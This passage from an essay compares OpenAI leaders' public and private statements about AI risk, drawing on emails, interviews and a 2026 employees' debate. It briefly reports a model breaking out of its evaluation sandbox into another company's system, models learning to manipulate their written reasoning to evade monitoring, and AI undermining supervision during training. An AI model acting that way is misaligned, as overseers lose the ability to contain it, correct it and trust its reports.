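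The comparison could still fit the culture, and it partly fits Sutskever himself, who had a chant, a ceremonial fire and a promised paradise. Hao told Hendrix that Sutskever had always believed things "with a religious fervor", and she mentioned a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* that, as a doctoral student, he did one-handed handstand push-ups when a research idea excited him. This also suggests a simpler explanation, that he was excitable long before his enthusiasm for AGI.

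The comparison to a religion is weaker for the staff. A faith normally has some agreed content, but in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalls a joke from the company's early days that every employee would define AGI differently. She considers this vagueness dangerous because people can read whatever ideology they like into the mission. It also means that employees chanting about AGI together were not affirming one doctrine. Farrell concedes that most people working on AI's existential risk are very probably not true believers, though he thinks a few are enough, because the funding and jobs pull everyone else in the same direction.

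A reader who commented under Farrell's post raised a more basic objection. The reader found it plausible that people might build "something smarter than us, that doesn't want what we want", pointed out that a catastrophe has to happen only once, and asked Farrell to justify his attitude to the risk itself, separately from his view of the people who believe in it. Another reader couldn't see why anyone would find the idea plausible. Its plausibility is the right thing to argue about, because the bathrobes have no bearing on whether an AI system could fool its makers, which depends on how training works.

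The chant and the effigy probably need different explanations. A chant at an office party takes no effort and can start by accident, and employees who had used the phrase half as a joke all year would have shouted it without much thought, though some surely meant it. The effigy took planning, since Sutskever had to choose an artist, explain what he wanted and get the figure to the retreat. People do go to that trouble for a joke, but his explanation of the figure was about a real research problem, and he soon had a team working on it. Sutskever's sincere concern and taste for theatre explain the burning better than irony or worship does.

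Neither event reveals much about the several hundred people who worked at OpenAI by the time of the firing. Most of them were not at the leadership retreat, and people at a party may join in a co-founder's chant for many reasons. Sutskever's colleagues also disagreed about him. After the firing, one OpenAI research scientist wrote that he "does not care about safety or humanity" and had acted out of ego and hunger for power. Another saw in him "a near sacred mandate to avoid doom at any cost", in the words of the narrator of *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*.

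## What Sutskever and Altman said in public and in private

The bunker remark became famous largely because it seemed to reveal something hidden. Many readers came to think that OpenAI's leaders reassured the public while telling their own staff to expect the worst. If so, their private statements should be darker than their public statements from about the same time. The two can be compared because Sutskever and Altman have talked publicly about AI risk for years, and a good deal of their early correspondence has come out in court.

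### Sutskever in the year of the bunker

On 5 July 2023, the same summer as the meeting with the new researchers, Sutskever and Leike announced their team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", that it might arrive within the decade, and that they had no reliable way to control it. They added in a footnote that their assumptions could fail if models learned to "successfully detect and undermine supervision during training". This public recruitment notice described roughly the same deceitful AI that the effigy represented.

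Five weeks earlier, he and Altman had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) quoted the statement in a list of Altman's worries. In October, Sutskever told *MIT Technology Review* that AGI would be "earth-shattering" and that it was obviously important for any superintelligence not to go rogue.

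Sutskever had been saying similar things on camera for years. In *iHuman*, a 2019 documentary by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, he said that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". He also said that a powerful AI might treat people the way people treat animals when they build a highway, without hating them but without asking their permission. *The Guardian* released a short film made from the same footage in November 2023.

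All of these public statements are darker than the bunker remark, because a bunker is useful only if somebody survives. Sutskever therefore made the danger sound at least as great in public as he did in the meeting.

Sutskever may have been less open about timing. Hao's sources say he thought AGI was imminent, whereas the July announcement says superintelligence "seems far off now". The two statements are compatible, since he and Leike explained in another footnote that they chose the word superintelligence to mean something far more capable than AGI, and he could have expected AGI very soon and superintelligence some years later. But a casual reader of the announcement would not have guessed how close he thought AGI was.

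The bunker remark does add one danger missing from Sutskever's public statements, which is that governments would want the technology badly enough to threaten the scientists who made it. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had published a post on the OpenAI website about how to govern superintelligence. They suggested an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, and called for "strong public oversight". The post treats governments as supervisors, while in Hao's paraphrase of the bunker talk they are among the people the scientists need protection from.

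That difference is real but not very large. Anyone who had heard Sutskever talk about dictatorships could have worked out that he expected states to fight over AGI. He also had an obvious reason to leave out the part about his own staff, since it would have been tactless to ask governments for regulation while telling them that OpenAI might have to hide from them. Or he may have thought it too speculative for a policy post.

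### What the founders wrote to each other

Unlike the bunker dialogue, emails from OpenAI's early years survive as documents. Musk's lawsuit made many of them public, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. Both sides chose emails that helped their case, so the collection isn't a fair sample of what the founders discussed. But the founders were writing to each other, years before they had any reason to expect that others would read the emails.

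The most important email dates from 20 September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and who would run it. Sutskever sent it to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. The copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* opens by calling the negotiation the "highest stakes conversation" he and Brockman had ever taken part in. Musk wanted to be chief executive and a major shareholder. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he didn't want such control, but that the negotiation had shown it mattered to him a great deal.

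Sutskever and Brockman also reminded Musk that the goal of OpenAI was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* takes its headline from that sentence. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would become such a dictator. They said they shared his fear, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

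Within two years Sutskever was openly voicing the same fear on film, though he named possible dictators only in private. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also quotes the part addressed to Altman, in which the two wrote that they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgement during the negotiation. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals.

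The email could be read as a bargaining move, since warning of a "dictatorship" helps someone who wants to deny a rival control of a company. But the argument could only work if everyone in the exchange thought AGI might give its owner that kind of power. OpenAI was a small laboratory with no product, yet its members seem to have been sincere in arguing over who should be trusted with that power. Most of what the founders kept from the public was their opinions of one another.

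A better example of Sutskever saying one thing in private and another in public concerns openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders promised to encourage researchers to publish their work. In an email of 2 January 2016, which OpenAI released in March 2024, Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, if only for recruitment. In March 2023, *The Verge* asked him why OpenAI had stopped sharing its research. "We were wrong," he said. "Flat out, we were wrong." He presented the decision as a change of mind, although he had expected it seven years earlier.

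He might have meant that the company had been wrong, or that it had gone on sharing for too long. Still, documents show that a founder held a belief that the public, and probably some recruits, would have wanted to know about. The belief also bears on risk, because he wanted secrecy in 2016 to keep an unscrupulous group with enough hardware from using OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe AI.

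### Altman's warnings and his supplies

Altman was making alarming public statements about AI before OpenAI existed. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email he sent Musk three months later, in which he says he has been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and has decided "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

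In 2015 Altman was no gloomier in private than in public, and he was more interested in competition. By 2023 the argument from the email had become official. In their May post on governing superintelligence, he and his co-founders gave two reasons for building the technology, that it would make the world much better and that it would be difficult to stop.

Altman's emergency supplies are the nearest thing to a bunker that anyone at OpenAI has admitted to owning. In 2016 he told some startup founders, with a *New Yorker* writer listening, that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a large piece of land at Big Sur on the California coast that he could fly to. SFist (2016) quotes the passage at length. Altman began with the threat of a lethal synthetic virus and listed an AI that "attacks us" and a nuclear war over resources as the other popular scenarios, though retellings tend to present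 his supplies as preparation for AI. His backup plan, flying to Thiel's house in New Zealand, was for a pandemic. He told Business Insider afterwards that most people who made such plans did not expect the world to end and were allowing for a "tiny amount of tail risk".

*The Atlantic*'s profile of Altman, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, published in the summer of 2023, quotes him as saying that in the worst AI future "no gas mask is helping anyone". That October, a few months after Sutskever's remark to the new researchers, the columnist Joanna Stern asked Altman at a *Wall Street Journal* event whether he had a bunker. Business Insider reported his answer: "I have like structures, but I wouldn't say a bunker." He didn't say what the structures were, but he said nothing of the kind would help "if AGI goes wrong". The two men don't really contradict each other, because Altman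 was talking about a hostile or uncontrolled AI and Sutskever, if Hao's paraphrase is right, was talking about hostile people.

Altman described the danger of AI in very different ways in 2023. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both* (Bove, 2023) reported that in January he said the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". In May he told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go "quite wrong". But when the *Atlantic* writer asked about the chance of an existential calamity, he said he had no exact number and was closer to 0.5% than to 50%. He could have meant both the January remark and the estimate, since the first was about how bad the worst case would be and the second about how likely it was, but a listener who heard only one would have a very different idea of what he believed from a listener who heard only the other.

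He sounded much calmer in December 2024. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". He still saw the dangers that he and others had warned about, but placed them later, in the long stretch between AGI and superintelligence. He may also have had a business reason to make AGI sound ordinary. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology at the time did not extend to anything that OpenAI's board declared to be AGI, and a lower bar would let the board declare it sooner.

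Judging from excerpts and reviews, neither Hao's nor Hagey's book includes a scene in which Altman privately admits to a bleaker forecast than his public ones. Both books show him telling different people different things. The clearest example is Murati's complaint that he said whatever got people to do what he wanted. Hao has also argued that he picked up Musk's way of talking about AI while trying to win him over as a partner, so the February 2015 blog post may have been written partly to appeal to Musk. Sutskever and Brockman's question about his primary motivation shows that even his co-founders weren't sure what he believed. The worry about Altman is more that nobody can tell which of his stated views he acts on than that he is hiding a darker one.

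### What they say now

The public statements have become darker again since 2024. In a November 2025 post, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything on the way, but that same month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now gave more weight to releasing AI gradually, because people need to see something they can't imagine before they can easily prepare for it. He predicted that AI companies would become far more "paranoid" once their systems felt powerful. He also said it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how.

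This is quite different from Sutskever's bunker remark. In 2023 he spoke of releasing AGI as a single event and wanted the scientists to be in a bunker when it happened, but if the technology is released gradually, there is no obvious time for them to go in.

During an evaluation, one of OpenAI's models broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and got into another company's system. *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Altman, in a September 2026 interview with the magazine, called this the company's biggest single wake-up call. He also said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. A few weeks later, he told Politico that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm from it, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should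 accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. One reason he gives is that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, is becoming less reliable. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing it out.

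In November Altman told the *New York Times* that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. On 30 November the two men published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or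 what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Altman and Brockman wrote there that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it. In 2015 Altman had told Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible. These statements are consistent if he thinks one company can refuse to build superintelligence but the world as a whole can't. But OpenAI's refusal would then leave superintelligence to somebody else, the outcome he founded the company to avoid. That is probably why the proposal is for limits that every laboratory accepts.

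### Hidden facts and hidden beliefs

The best argument that OpenAI withheld information from the public comes from its own staff. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well the protective measures worked and how likely various harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. The signers asked for anonymous ways to raise concerns and for an end to agreements that stopped former staff from criticising their employers.

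The signatories were in a position to know, and several risked money or careers by signing. They gave no examples, presumably because they were bound to secrecy. But their complaint was mostly about facts, such as test results and the state of safeguards, which a company can hide even if its leaders often talk publicly about extinction.

Pachocki gives a good example in his essay, apparently unintentionally. He recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague, Szymon, stayed at the office after the first results of a project called RLSlow convinced them that OpenAI could scale up training reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They spent the night taking in the idea that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", and "wondering how to alert people". OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. So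 for more than a year, the public heard the leaders' warnings without knowing about one of the main results that made those warnings urgent to people inside OpenAI.

Companies often keep promising research secret, and publishing this result would have helped competitors copy it, which might have made things more dangerous. Pachocki was also recalling the night three years later, in an essay meant to persuade. But OpenAI had evidence that governments would have found useful in 2023, when they were deciding how seriously to take AI, and even the company's own directors had found Altman less than forthcoming.

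*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the Superalignment team, that the team never got anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. If that is right, the company's leaders sounded more worried in public than they acted in private, which is the reverse of what the bunker story suggests.

The employees' letter weakens the argument that if Altman or Sutskever had held much darker private views, somebody would have leaked them by now. Until 2024, departing staff had to sign agreements not to disparage the company or risk losing their shares, and some may have kept quiet about more than test results. The emails and the sworn testimony are better evidence, since no such agreement kept them out of court.

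### Warnings as promotion

Some critics suspect the opposite, that the leaders exaggerate the danger because it is good for business. In their view, a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and that appeals to investors. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that Pachocki's call for a slowdown came out on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) covered the two posts together, including OpenAI's statement that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) covers both the risk to humanity and the timing of OpenAI's sale of shares to the public.

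A Chinese commentary that 虎嗅网 republished in September 2026 argues that people who produce fear gain influence from it, and that audits and compulsory standards protect the leading companies' position by law, since a rival that has to slow down can never catch up. It also finds a contradiction in Pachocki's essay, which calls for a slowdown but says the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI. The commentary calls this an arms-race argument and concludes that if OpenAI has to be the fastest, the general slowdown cannot happen.

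That last objection is a good one, but OpenAI has since slowed down a little. Altman and Brockman say the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Because the pause came after an agent had escaped, it is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to accidents than that it will slow down before one happens.

Sutskever's warnings were probably not just advertising, because he also gave them when no customers were listening. He wrote about an AGI dictatorship to two colleagues, and he was still talking about the dangers of AGI in meetings six years later. Private talk can be promotional too, but it is hard to believe that he kept up a sales pitch to his closest colleagues for that long.

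Doubts about sincerity are harder to dismiss for Altman. His tone has changed with the year and the audience, and the private record shows that he was thinking about Google as much as about extinction. He may still be sincere, since his basic position has stayed much the same since 2015: AI could be catastrophic, nobody can stop it, and OpenAI should therefore be among the first to build it. That position also suits the head of an AI company very well. The commentary's point about regulation doesn't depend on his sincerity, because a rule that entrenches OpenAI would do so whether or not Altman was afraid when he asked for it.
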